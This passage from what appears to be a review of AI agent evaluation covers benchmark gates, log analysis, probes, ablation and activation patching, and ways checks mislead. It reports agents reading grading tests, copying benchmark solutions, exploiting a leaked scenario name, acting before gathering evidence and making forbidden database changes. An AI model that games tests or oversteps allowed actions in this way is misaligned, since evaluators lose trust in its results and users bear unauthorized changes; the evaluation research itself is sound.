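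Without the gate, an agent could cite readings from an earlier strip with a different stiffness, or invent readings to fit a guess. Guessing would add little to the average score, because even the best fixed answer for each experiment is accurate enough in only 4% of cases on average. But an evaluator looking at a single accurate answer still needs the readings to tell whether it came from a measurement, a lucky guess or a leak.

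The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks. In the 30 measuring experiments, 61.6% of the numerical answers that agents submitted were accurate enough. When an accurate answer still failed, the agent had missed another requirement, such as obtaining the necessary evidence or putting the equipment back in order. This last step was one of the most common points of failure for the strongest agents. An evaluator who wants to know whether agents measured properly should therefore look at the results for each requirement separately.

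The agents' main difficulty was obtaining the readings. When the experimenters supplied good readings as text for 27 of the experiments, the agents calculated the right answer in 96% to 100% of them, but they succeeded in at most 48% when they had to take the readings themselves.

### Reading the clock

*PM-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent remembers to do things at the right moment during a simulated week. Of its 83 tasks, 26 depend on the time, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. The agent can't see the clock unless it asks for the time. It might guess from a description of dinner ending that it is about nine o'clock, and so take the medication at the right time.

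In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) ran this benchmark with a gate between the agent and its actions. The gate allows an action only if a separate call to the same model finds the action's trigger in the text or in the answer to a query. It refuses a time-based action if the agent hasn't read the clock, even if the timing is correct. The agent learns of the refusal at the next step and can then read the clock and try again, as long as the task is no more than an hour late.

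*EmbodiedLab*'s gates grade a finished run, whereas this one constrains the agent during the run. If it works properly, every completed time-based action follows a clock reading, because the gate blocks the others. The completed actions therefore don't show whether the agent would have checked the time on its own. To find that out, an evaluator has to count the actions the gate blocked, or run the agent without the gate and inspect the record.

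A gate that acts during the run can also make the agent perform worse. With Qwen3.6-35B, the smaller of two agents, the model call behind the gate identified only 37% of the tasks that were due. The gate blocked about 21.5 actions per run, 16.8 of which were due, and the agent's F1 score fell from 0.63 to 0.55. These figures cover all triggers, not only the clock. With the larger Qwen3-235B, the gate blocked fewer than two actions per run, and the F1 score was 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the agent alone.

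Showing the larger agent a list of pending tasks and their triggers worked better, with a score of 0.77. But the list didn't get the agent to check the clock. The agent still missed about 12 time-based tasks per run, as well as all 15 tasks whose triggers appeared only in a channel it had to query.

### What the record has to contain

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that passed a test even though the lookups it was supposed to make had failed. The agent had to find the fabricated references in a bibliography and was instructed to search Google Scholar and PubMed, look up each reference's DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) in the Crossref registry, and run a validation script.

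The agent noticed three references with generic titles and suspicious DOI prefixes such as 10.1234. It searched Crossref by title instead of by DOI and found the real references, but only loose matches for the three suspicious ones. It then tried two ordinary search engines, but its code couldn't extract any titles from the results. The Google Scholar script failed because a software component was missing. The agent then correctly reported the three references as fabricated and passed all nine tests.

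An ordinary log of this run shows that the agent launched the Google Scholar script. Bühler and colleagues also recorded the system calls and network traffic of every program the agent started, and these show that the script never contacted another computer. A gate that only looked for the command would have given the agent credit for a search that didn't happen. It could also miss evidence the agent did obtain, because a script can read files or fetch data that the agent's log doesn't mention. A successful connection doesn't show that anything useful came back, as with the two search engines, so the evaluator also needs the tools' outputs.

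Kirgis and colleagues define log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs, which includes checking what evidence the agent obtained. Instructions and background information may come from the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. An evaluator who claims that an agent never received some information has to check all of these sources. Evaluators can also use logs to find out whether the agent got its answer from the wrong place. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents found the solutions to hacking challenges on blogs, or reproduced a study's figures by reading a text file instead of running the analysis.

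Two of AgentSpy's developers inspected 88 task-model pairs in which all three runs had passed. In 15 pairs (17%), at least one run reached the result without using the guidance supplied with the task, and in 16 (18%), at least one run included unrelated activity. Some of this behaviour was harmless, as an agent that ignores the guidance may have a good method of its own. The serious problems included six cases in which the agent read the tests used for grading and two in which it used the benchmark's own solution.

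### Requiring information without prescribing a route

The agent in the bibliography example had some evidence that the three suspicious references were fabricated, because its Crossref searches found the real titles it looked up but not those three. Bühler and colleagues consider the method flawed because a title, unlike a DOI, doesn't uniquely identify a publication. Their objection is reasonable, since the agent might not have suspected a fabricated reference with an ordinary title and a realistic DOI. But a gate that required Google Scholar would also have failed an agent that carefully checked every DOI through another service.

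A general objection to required steps is that they penalize valid methods the evaluator didn't think of. Bühler and colleagues partly accept this objection. Their system reports the fraction of supplied guidance files that the agent used (2 of 14 in this run) and lets a developer decide whether that matters.

Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by requiring the agent to have certain information without prescribing how it gets it. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that take actions such as issuing refunds. Before refunding a charge, an agent must establish the charge's amount, that it is a duplicate, and that it is eligible for a refund. The agent can collect these facts in any order and by any valid route, but they must be about the charge it refunds. If it reads the amount of one charge and refunds another, it fails the check even if both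 were $49.99.

When agents acted in tasks that called for a single action, they did so before they had all the required evidence in 37% to 67% of runs, depending on the model and the software around it. Once they had the evidence, they usually acted correctly, doing so in at least 93% of runs for nine of the ten combinations of model and software. This suggests that the check detects a real weakness and not just unusual methods, though some of the early actions would have been correct.

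The metal strip in *EmbodiedLab* shows how precise an information requirement can be. The strip bends under a weight, and the clamp also turns slightly, so each reading depends on both unknown stiffnesses. In the standard formula for a beam, a force F at distance a from the clamp lowers the strip at that point by

F × (a³/3B + a²/K)

where B is the bending stiffness and K is the clamp's stiffness. Suppose the agent takes all its readings at a distance of 0.3 m. A strip with B = 5 and K = 150 sinks by 2.4 mm per newton, and so does one with B = 4.5 and K = 225. Heavier weights don't help, because they increase both deflections in the same proportion. At 0.15 m, however, the strips sink by 0.375 and 0.350 mm per newton, a difference that the indicator can easily detect.

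A hundred readings at 0.3 m would therefore not give the agent the information it needs, but a few readings at two distances could. The agent could also leave the weight in place and move the indicator. To locate failures in this experiment, *EmbodiedLab* uses a milestone that requires the readings to be sufficient to determine both unknowns, whichever method produced them.

Requiring a particular step is fair if the agent can't get the information without it. This is roughly true of the clock in *PM-Bench*, although a description of the evening may give the agent some idea of the time. It is also true when the correct answer is that something doesn't exist. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives the example of asking whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. An agent that answers "no" without searching the places where such reports are kept may be right, but it fails the paper's check because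 it has little basis for the answer. In another case, two language models acting as judges gave a plausible answer at least 0.85 out of 1, but it scored zero on the check because the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on.

It can be hard to tell whether a check requires necessary information or just a particular method. *EmbodiedLab*'s spring experiment requires readings with at least four different weights, but a physicist might reasonably argue that fewer would be enough. An evaluator who sets such a requirement should examine some of the runs that fail only because of it, since the agent may have used a valid method the evaluator didn't foresee.

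Following a prescribed method also doesn't guarantee good evidence. In five of the laboratory's experiments, the researchers gave three agents tools that carried out each physical operation. The agents then succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. When the researchers also gave them written instructions, their success rates fell to 80%, 70% and 40%. The agents sometimes followed the instructions without watching the equipment, for example by reading a pointer before the tray had stopped moving. The sample is too small to show that instructions generally lower success rates.

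### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Requiring an agent to obtain information does not show that it used what it found, even when the requirement is well designed. When Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable in 43 tasks, three agents still took the action that depended on it in about half of the runs. They had queried the tool that should have returned the record in 65 of the 66 runs in which they acted, so a check for the query alone would have passed nearly all of those runs.

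Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied this problem in agents that do scientific work. They ran more than 25,000 trials in eight areas, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. They tested three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each with two kinds of surrounding software. In a statistical model of the agents' success, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the surrounding software for only 1.5%.

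For a sample of the runs, a language model labelled each step of the agent's written reasoning as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. It then marked which steps depended on which. This made it possible to search for patterns such as a result that no later step used:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained evidence and continued without using it | 68% |
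| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent changed its mind after evidence against its hypothesis | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The labels seem fairly reliable, since they matched human experts' labels 95.7% of the time on 25 runs. But the 68% is hard to interpret. The agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, in the areas where they mainly had to carry out a known procedure. They also did best in those areas, so some of the unused results may not have mattered. The labels also depend on what the agent wrote, and a model can use a result without mentioning it. The low rate at which agents changed their minds is more worrying for tasks such as identifying an unknown substance, where a good investigator often has to abandon a first guess. All three models are now old, so current agents may do better.

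Another approach is to ask the agent to explain its result and to grade the explanation separately. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent designs drones by deciding how well to protect each component. It can test up to 200 drones in at most ten batches before submitting a final design, which the game tries out on 1,000 drones. Success is the share that survive. Language models also grade the agent's written report out of 16 points, 11 of which are for causal reasoning.

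The game contains traps for agents that rely on correlations. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Bad weather destroys some antennas, and the drones that lose them are more likely to return. The agent therefore sees many returning drones with damaged antennas and may decide to strengthen the antenna, which makes the drones easier to detect.

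The best of 30 models averaged a survival rate of 68.0%, when the best possible rate was 78% to 85% depending on the scenario. Only 5% to 7% of runs received credit for causal reasoning. In a second group of scenarios, two runs reached the best possible survival rate, and both scored zero for causal reasoning. In the antenna scenarios, however, runs with higher survival also tended to have better explanations, so success there was some, though not strong, evidence of understanding.

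The explanations also helped predict how well a design would hold up. Among runs in which 75% to 85% of the test drones had survived, designs with a good causal explanation did 3.0 percentage points better in the final trial than in testing, while the others did 4.5 points worse. An agent that understands why its design works is presumably less likely to be misled by a lucky result in a small batch.

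A written report is only indirect evidence of how the agent chose its design, because the agent may have worked out the explanation afterwards, or have understood the mechanism but described it badly. The three models that graded the reports also agreed only moderately about causal reasoning. The record of the designs that an agent tried can be checked without a judge. In about 10% of the antenna runs, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna but submitted a much stronger one. One agent saw 70% of its drones survive with a protection value of 5, and then submitted a design with a value of 10. This looks like a failure to use evidence, though the evidence may have been weak, since a survival rate of 70% in a batch of 20 drones has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

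Chen and colleagues also found that some reports contained more than the agents should have known, because the game's software had been revealing the name of the scenario. One name included the words "trap" and "shift", from which an agent concluded that conditions would change before the final trial. In the affected runs, access to the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The researchers removed the leak before collecting their main results. An agent that had read the name could have scored well on both survival and explanation without learning the mechanism from its drones, and an evaluator could find out where it got the information only by checking the record of the run.

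## Checks on the agent's internal computation

The record of a run can show that the crate was in the camera's view, but not that the robot used the camera's image of it. If the robot runs on a neural network, an evaluator with access to the network can look for evidence that the robot did. The network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers, the last of which produces an action. Researchers can read a variable from the activations, remove part of them, or replace them with activations from another episode.

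### Reading a variable with a probe

To find out whether a robot's network contains the crate's location, a researcher runs the robot in many episodes and saves the activations h of one layer just before the robot chooses a bay. The researcher labels each saved list "left" or "right", according to where the crate really was, and trains a probe on most of them. A typical probe calculates

P(right) = σ(w·h + b)

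where w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Only the probe learns, and the robot's network stays as it was. The researcher then tries the probe on the remaining episodes. If it does much better than guessing, the layer contains information about the crate's location in episodes like these.

The robot may still not use that information. The lamp-following robot's camera also captures the crate, so the crate's image enters the network's first layers whether or not it affects the choice of bay. A probe might read the crate's location from those layers almost perfectly. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports tests on artificial data in which a probe could extract a property with high accuracy even though the network didn't need it for its task.

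Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a similar gap in six language models, each tested at eight points in its training. At the earliest point, a probe could already read the target variable almost perfectly in every model, with an AUC of at least 0.99. The largest model's own answers were barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.524, which rose to 0.909 by the end of training. Xun also pushed the activations in the direction w that the probe had learned, with no detectable effect on the answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. This shows that a direction that is good for reading a variable may be useless for changing what the model does, though the models may still have used the variable in some other form.

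A probe can also succeed without reading the intended variable. In the original warehouse, the lamp marks the correct bay 98% of the time, so a probe that reads the lamp instead of the crate's location would score 98%. The researcher should therefore test the probe in episodes where separate coin tosses decide where the crate goes and which bay the lamp marks. A probe that reads the lamp would then be right only half the time.

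Another danger is that a flexible probe does the work itself, for example by memorizing which scenes go with which label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this, the control task, which only the probe itself can learn. For the robot, one could assign each floor pattern a random label and train a second probe of the same kind to output it. The probe's selectivity is then

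selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A probe that gets 95% on the crate and 90% on the random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the network. A probe that gets 90% and 52% has a selectivity of 38 points, which makes it stronger evidence. In the paper's part-of-speech experiments, linear probes were more selective than larger ones of similar accuracy.

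A probe's control has to account for any other information the probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

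It also helps to train a probe on the robot's raw camera images. If the crate's location is as easy to read from the images as from a layer of the network, reading it from that layer reveals little about what the network has computed.

### Removing a component

In an ablation, the researcher disables part of the network, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average, and reruns the same episodes to see which actions change. To remove a variable instead of a component, the researcher can use the direction w that a probe has learned. If w has length 1, the calculation

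h′ = h − (w·h)w

subtracts the part of h that lies in that direction. The variable may also be present in other directions, so the researcher trains a new probe on what remains, subtracts again, and repeats this until no probe of that kind works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes removing information in this way to see whether outputs change, which researchers call amnesic probing.

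If the crate and the lamp are independent, removing the crate's location from the internal state of the robot that looks for the crate should reduce its success to about 50%. The same removal should not change the lamp-follower's choices, even if a probe could read the crate's location equally well in both robots.

Real results are harder to interpret because ablation can cause other damage, such as leaving a robot unable to steer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* points out that if a model keeps its accuracy after losing some information, it didn't need that information, but a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that it did. Researchers therefore compare the ablation with removing random parts of the same size, and check that the agent can still do things that don't depend on the variable.

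Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of control in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, while it followed an instruction to judge factual statements incorrectly. A probe could read a signal related to truth from the model's activations. The researchers split the activations into 16,384 simpler features and ranked them once by how strongly the probe's weights aligned with them and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

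Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6% of the answers, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes weren't due to a general breakdown.

The researchers had selected those features partly for their influence on the answer, so the 27% is unsurprising. The small effect of the probe's other features is more informative. It arose partly because the probe ranking ignored how active each feature was. When the researchers took activity into account, removing 16 features changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the top 16 in the original ranking.

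The direction of the changes also matters. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, without making the model more accurate. The features influenced the answers, but someone who only counted the changes might have wrongly concluded that removing them made the model honest.

### Replacing an internal state

Ablation can show that an agent needs some information. To find out whether a particular state directs the action, researchers replace it with the same state from another episode, a method known as activation patching. For the robot, the steps are:

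1. Run an episode with the crate on the right and save the state of interest.
2. Run an episode with the crate on the left, in which the robot normally goes left.
3. Repeat this second episode, but insert the saved state at the same point in the computation.
4. See whether the robot now goes right.

If it does, the inserted state was enough to redirect the robot, even though the camera still showed the crate on the left. This is the most direct evidence that an agent's actions depend on a variable through an internal state. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is away. A model that follows the story should answer that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, where he left the chocolate. If a researcher edits the model's representation of Maxi's belief to point to the green cupboard,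 and the answer changes to match, that representation is probably involved in producing the answer.

The two episodes should differ only in the crate's location. If the lamp is also on the right in the first and on the left in the second, the inserted state may carry the lamp's position, and the lamp-following robot will turn right as well. To control for the disturbance caused by the insertion itself, the researcher should also insert a state from a different episode with the crate on the left. The robot should still go left.

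A successful replacement is more informative when it covers only a small part of the network. Replacing every activation would make almost any agent act as it did in the other episode, because it would amount to running that episode.

Patching can also narrow down where a variable has its effect, which a probe often can't. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe that worked almost perfectly at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. The probe's accuracy therefore didn't single out layer 5, where interventions on the activations had their largest effect.

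### An agent on a grid with a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes and patching on a single agent, GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The agent received a text map of a square grid, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, and chose one move at a time towards a goal. It was instructed to take as few steps as possible.

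The agent made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. In the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% in the largest. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated, mirrored or transposed a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. The agent therefore didn't seem to depend on a particular layout, such as having the goal in one corner.

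The researchers then added a key to the grids. In one type of grid, the agent needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal. Another had a key but no door. A third had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the researchers compared these grids with the same grids without the key.

| Grid | Success rate | Runs in which the agent collected the key |
|---|---|---|
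| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Same two paths, no key | 75.5% | – |

A task-success test would hardly distinguish the first two types of grid. The agent collected the key every time there was a door and in about a sixth of runs when there was none, which shows that it mostly tracked whether it needed the key. But in the grids with no door, 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the useless key. The instructions explained that keys open doors, which may have made the key more attractive.

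The two-path result is weaker evidence. Both paths were equally short, so choosing the one with the key wasn't a mistake. The success rate was 4.1 percentage points lower with the key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

To look for an internal map, the researchers saved activations from just before the model began its written reasoning. They trained probes to predict from these activations and a cell's coordinates whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A nonlinear probe was right for about 70% of cells and a linear one for 39%. The nonlinear probe may have done better because the model stores the map in a complicated form, or because the probe computes part of the map itself. The decoded maps were blurred. They nearly always marked the goal's true cell as "goal", but often marked its neighbours too, and they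 showed walls poorly. On average, the probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were within about two steps of the true ones.

The decoded maps may explain some of the agent's errors. Depending on grid size, 42% to 74% of its non-optimal moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of these errors came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. A success score can't distinguish between these explanations, so doing so would be an advantage of examining the agent's internal computation. However, there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal, so some mistakes will match an inaccurate map by chance. The agent's moves also fitted the true grid slightly better than the decoded map at every grid size, which suggests that the agent had information the probe missed.

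The researchers also used a probe to predict the agent's next ten moves, to test whether its activations encode a plan. The probe predicted all ten at once, because predicting them one by one could have let it construct a plan from its own earlier guesses. Its accuracy on the first move rose from 40% before the agent's written reasoning to 54% after it. Its accuracy on all of the first four moves together fell from 13% to 9%, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell, from 75% to 60%. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes the model's activations encode more about the next move and less about the overall layout and longer plans.

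A probe could beat random guessing just by learning that agents tend to keep going in the same direction, so random guessing is a weak baseline. The probe also predicted the model's move only 54% of the time, even though the model's choice was usually nearly certain by the end of its reasoning. The information may have been at a position in the text that the probe didn't read, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

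Finally, the researchers tested whether the states they had probed controlled the agent's moves. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common, then copied activations from the agent's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying activations at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying them at all layers always did. In a control where both grids had the same optimal move, the agent's move stayed the same all 144 times.

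Arghal and colleagues think the relevant information is spread across layers, so when they replace the activations at one layer, the unchanged layers can compensate. That is plausible, but copying activations at all layers comes close to showing the model the other grid, so its success is not strong evidence for any particular internal map. The study shows that a rough map is present and that the agent's moves broadly agree with it. It is still unclear whether the agent uses the map to choose its moves.

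### When a probe does better than the model

In the grid study, the agent performed well, but it was unclear whether it used the information the probe found. A model can also fail to use information in its own activations. In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, a written record of controlled experiments on a simulated system. They then asked it a yes-or-no question about which variable an action directly affected or how long the effect took.

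The researchers trained probes on the model's activations for 12 families of systems and tested them on six others. They replaced the names of actions and states with neutral words, in a fresh random order each time, so that a probe couldn't recognize a mechanism by its name. They also trained a simple text classifier that saw only the question. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.5:

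| Source of the answer | Original systems | Renamed systems | Changed delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | 0.736 | 0.611 | 0.000 |
| Model's own yes or no | 0.653 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.583 |
| Nonlinear probe, last layer | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.250 |

On the original systems, the linear probe did much better than the model's own answers, although both relied on the same activations. The researchers had calibrated the yes-or-no scores, so a preference for one answer doesn't explain the difference. The activations apparently contained information about the mechanisms that the model failed to turn into correct answers.

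The text classifier scored 0.736 from the wording alone, which makes the probe's 0.958 less impressive. The last column, where the delays changed, is more revealing. The text classifier was wrong every time, evidently because the wording that had pointed to the right answer now pointed to the wrong one. The linear probe fell nearly to chance and the nonlinear probe fell well below it. A probe that had read the delay from the experimental record should have stayed accurate.

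In a separate experiment, the same model chose which actions to try in a simulated system, with a prompt that encouraged causal reasoning. When the agent's memory accepted every proposed causal link, the links had an F1 score of 0.163 and included an average of 82 false ones. In 32 of those, the supposed target was only a readout, like a gauge that shows a change elsewhere. When a filter accepted only links that passed checks against the experimental evidence, the F1 score rose to between 0.68 and 0.73.

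The probe's 0.958 is more fairly compared with 0.653 than with 0.163, because the first two figures come from the same questions. For those questions, the model received a complete record and answered yes or no, while in the experiment that produced 0.163 it had to gather the evidence itself. The gap between 0.958 and 0.163 therefore doesn't show that the model encoded the right links but failed to propose them. The model is also old and small, and current models may make better use of the information they encode.

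### Do evaluators need to look inside?

Cherep and colleagues think evaluators should concentrate on better behavioural tests, which means analysing sequences of actions, changing the environment systematically and watching how agents interact. They consider research on models' internals complementary. They think it can support strong claims about causes inside a system, but that its findings are hard to translate into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. The grid study illustrates this difficulty. The agent's attraction to useless keys is probably the study's most useful result for predicting how the agent will behave elsewhere, and the researchers found it by watching the agent's moves.

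*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) argues that behaviour alone can't establish whether a system is an agent, because systems that behave alike can work very differently. The paper also points out that circumstances can hide a capacity, as when the best poker player loses because of bad cards. The poker example seems to support observing more hands at least as much as examining the player's internal workings. The first argument is stronger, but how strong it is depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

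Moving the crate throughout a stated range of conditions is enough to test whether the robot's action tracks the crate over that range. A probe or a patch can't replace that test, because a state that controls the action in one warehouse may not follow the crate in another. To show that the robot remembers where it saw the crate, the evaluator has to rule out other ways of carrying the information. Déletang and colleagues did this from outside the agent, by pushing it away from the wall it was following. Patching the supposed memory would test the claim more directly. The theorems about memory guarantee that a successful agent carries the relevant difference somewhere, but they don't confirm that a researcher has found the right place.

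*Compositional Underdetermination in AI Agents* calls for a diagnostic result alongside the behavioural one, and *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends combining evidence from behaviour, representations and mechanisms. The book finds that evidence from representations and mechanisms is mostly missing for agents built on language models. For language models on their own, this evidence is strongest for internal models of the world, but only in limited domains such as board games.

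Internal evidence also helps an evaluator decide what to test next. An evaluator might not think to test the lamp until an ablation shows that the robot's choice depends on features that respond to bright lights. Internal evidence is also useful when changing the variable would be dangerous or impossible, such as when an agent is supposed to react to a fire in a chemical plant. The evaluator could insert the internal state that a simulated fire produces and see whether the agent raises the alarm, though the state in a real fire might differ.

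No method can find information in an agent that never received it. Suppose a button always changes a valve and its gauge at the same moment. The button might move the valve, which moves the gauge, or it might act on the gauge, which controls the valve. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an agent's training data would be the same in both cases, no probe of the agent's final state can reliably determine which case is true. If the two cases are equally likely, the best possible probe is wrong half the time.

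Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, so outside evaluators often can't inspect activations and can usually only send inputs and observe outputs. Arghal and colleagues had this problem when they tried grids that the agent could see only in part. GPT-OSS-20B kept returning to places it had already visited and entering known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking behaved similarly, but its weights are private, so they could study only its moves and the reasoning it displayed. They left these grids for later work, so their study doesn't test whether the agent remembers parts of a grid it can no longer see.

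An evaluator without access to an agent's weights can still replace state that the agent keeps as text. Suppose an agent writes the crate's location in a notes file and reads the file before choosing a bay. The evaluator can swap in the notes from an episode with the crate in the other bay and see whether the agent follows them. This works only for what the agent writes down, and the agent may also have the location from an earlier message or a new camera image.

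## Combining the checks, and how the checks themselves can mislead

An evaluator who has run a success test and a structure-specific gate has to combine the two results into one verdict. Averaging them lets an agent make up for a missing dependence by doing well at something else.

Suppose the original crate test counts for 80% of a robot's grade, and success in episodes where the lamp marks the wrong bay counts for the other 20%. The lamp-following robot scores 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 0% = 78.4%. A short-sighted robot that looks for the crate and finds it 72.5% of the time in both kinds of episode scores 72.5%. The weighted average therefore ranks the robot that ignores the crate above the robot that tracks it imperfectly. If the evaluator instead requires a robot to pass both the behaviour check and the gate, the lamp-follower's 98% can't make up for its 0%. The short-sighted robot may fail too,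 because it brings back too few crates, so the evaluator should report both results as well as the verdict.

A compromise is to cap an agent's score for certain violations, however good the rest of its work is. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, first rejects any run that crashes or produces no output. It then grades the remaining runs on a rubric that includes such caps. Of 113 graded runs, 33 triggered at least one cap, and in 15 the cap determined the final score.

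### What a joint pass is worth

Suppose trackers and non-trackers pass the two checks at the rates below, and that the checks are independent within each group, so passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the other.

| Agent | Passes behaviour check | Passes gate | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Non-tracker | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |

If the agent is equally likely to be either, a pass on the behaviour check alone leaves the probability that it is a tracker at 0.5. A pass on both raises it to

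0.76 / (0.76 + 0.095) ≈ 0.89

The whole increase comes from the gate, which trackers pass eight times as often as non-trackers. The behaviour check is still needed because a robot can track the crate perfectly and drop it every time.

The probability that an agent is a tracker also depends on the starting odds. If the training method produces a tracker only one time in ten, a joint pass raises the probability to just 0.47. From even odds, an agent that passes the behaviour check but fails the gate still has a 0.18 probability of being a tracker.

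A second gate with the same pass rates would raise the probability that a passing agent is a tracker from 0.89 to 0.98 if it were independent of the first. But suppose both gates move the crate with the same forklift, and every non-tracker that passes does so by following the tyre marks. Any agent that passes one gate will then pass the other, and the probability stays at 0.89. An evaluator learns more from gates that are unlikely to share a flaw, such as moving the crate and replacing the robot's internal state.

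With more gates, the evaluator also rejects more trackers. If trackers pass each of five independent gates 90% of the time, they pass all five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the evaluator rejects 41% of them. Running each gate three times and taking the majority result would reduce the rejection rate to 13%, provided that trackers fail only by chance. Running each gate once and accepting agents that pass at least four would reduce it to 8%. That is reasonable if all five gates test the same dependence. But if one tests memory and another tests the use of a sensor, an agent with no memory could pass, which is the same problem that made averaging unsuitable.

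### Matching the gate to the claim

A gate supports only the claim it tests. The task with the two closed doors is suitable for testing a claim about memory, as long as nothing visible after the doors close reveals the crate's location.

A claim that the robot acts on its beliefs needs a different gate, in which the robot's belief is false. Someone could move the crate while the robot is away and cannot find out. A robot that acts on its belief will go to the bay where it last saw the crate, so it will pass the gate but fail to fetch the crate. Because the behaviour check and the gate then require opposite outcomes, the evaluator has to run them in separate episodes.

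If the claim is that the robot knows about a causal link, such as that the crate's weight switches on the lamp, the gate has to test whether the robot distinguishes cause from effect. The robot should put a crate in the left bay when its task is to light the left lamp, but it shouldn't switch on the lamp when its task is to get a crate into the left bay.

Kalaitzidis recommends starting with the claim, deriving what it requires of the system, and only then asking whether the test can distinguish the claimed ability from simpler substitutes. By his standard, a test fails if a system without the mechanism can pass it or if it can't single out a system that has the mechanism.

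The gate must also observe the state in which success is defined, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes from an experiment with an AI judge. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives an example from tau2-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In 11 episodes, human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed the database when the rules didn't allow it, for example by cancelling a reservation. A language model that judged the transcripts passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what input it received, because the conversations ended politely. A stronger model passed six. A simple program that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred caught all 11.

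The program had an advantage because the benchmark's answer key specified whether there should be a change. A company serving real customers has no such key. The program also didn't check what the agent changed, so it would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation. Still, the judge's failure shows that a check can give stable results when repeated without measuring the right thing. The judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of episodes when it judged them twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%.

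Even a gate that tests the right claim may be easy to pass by accident. *Bounded Loops* (2026) catalogues defects in the gates of 69 automated workflows. In 47 instances, the item the gate was supposed to check had disappeared, so any statement about all of its parts was true because there were no parts left to check. In 14 others, the item had kept its structure but lost its content, and the gate checked only the structure. Similarly, if a gate requires the robot never to enter an empty bay, a robot that never moves will pass.

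### A choice pattern read as planning

Psychologists and neuroscientists have spent more than a decade finding out how the two-step task, a carefully designed check, can mislead. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) used the task in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* to separate planning from habit. It takes the logic of the experiments in which rats' food lost its value and extends it to hundreds of choices.

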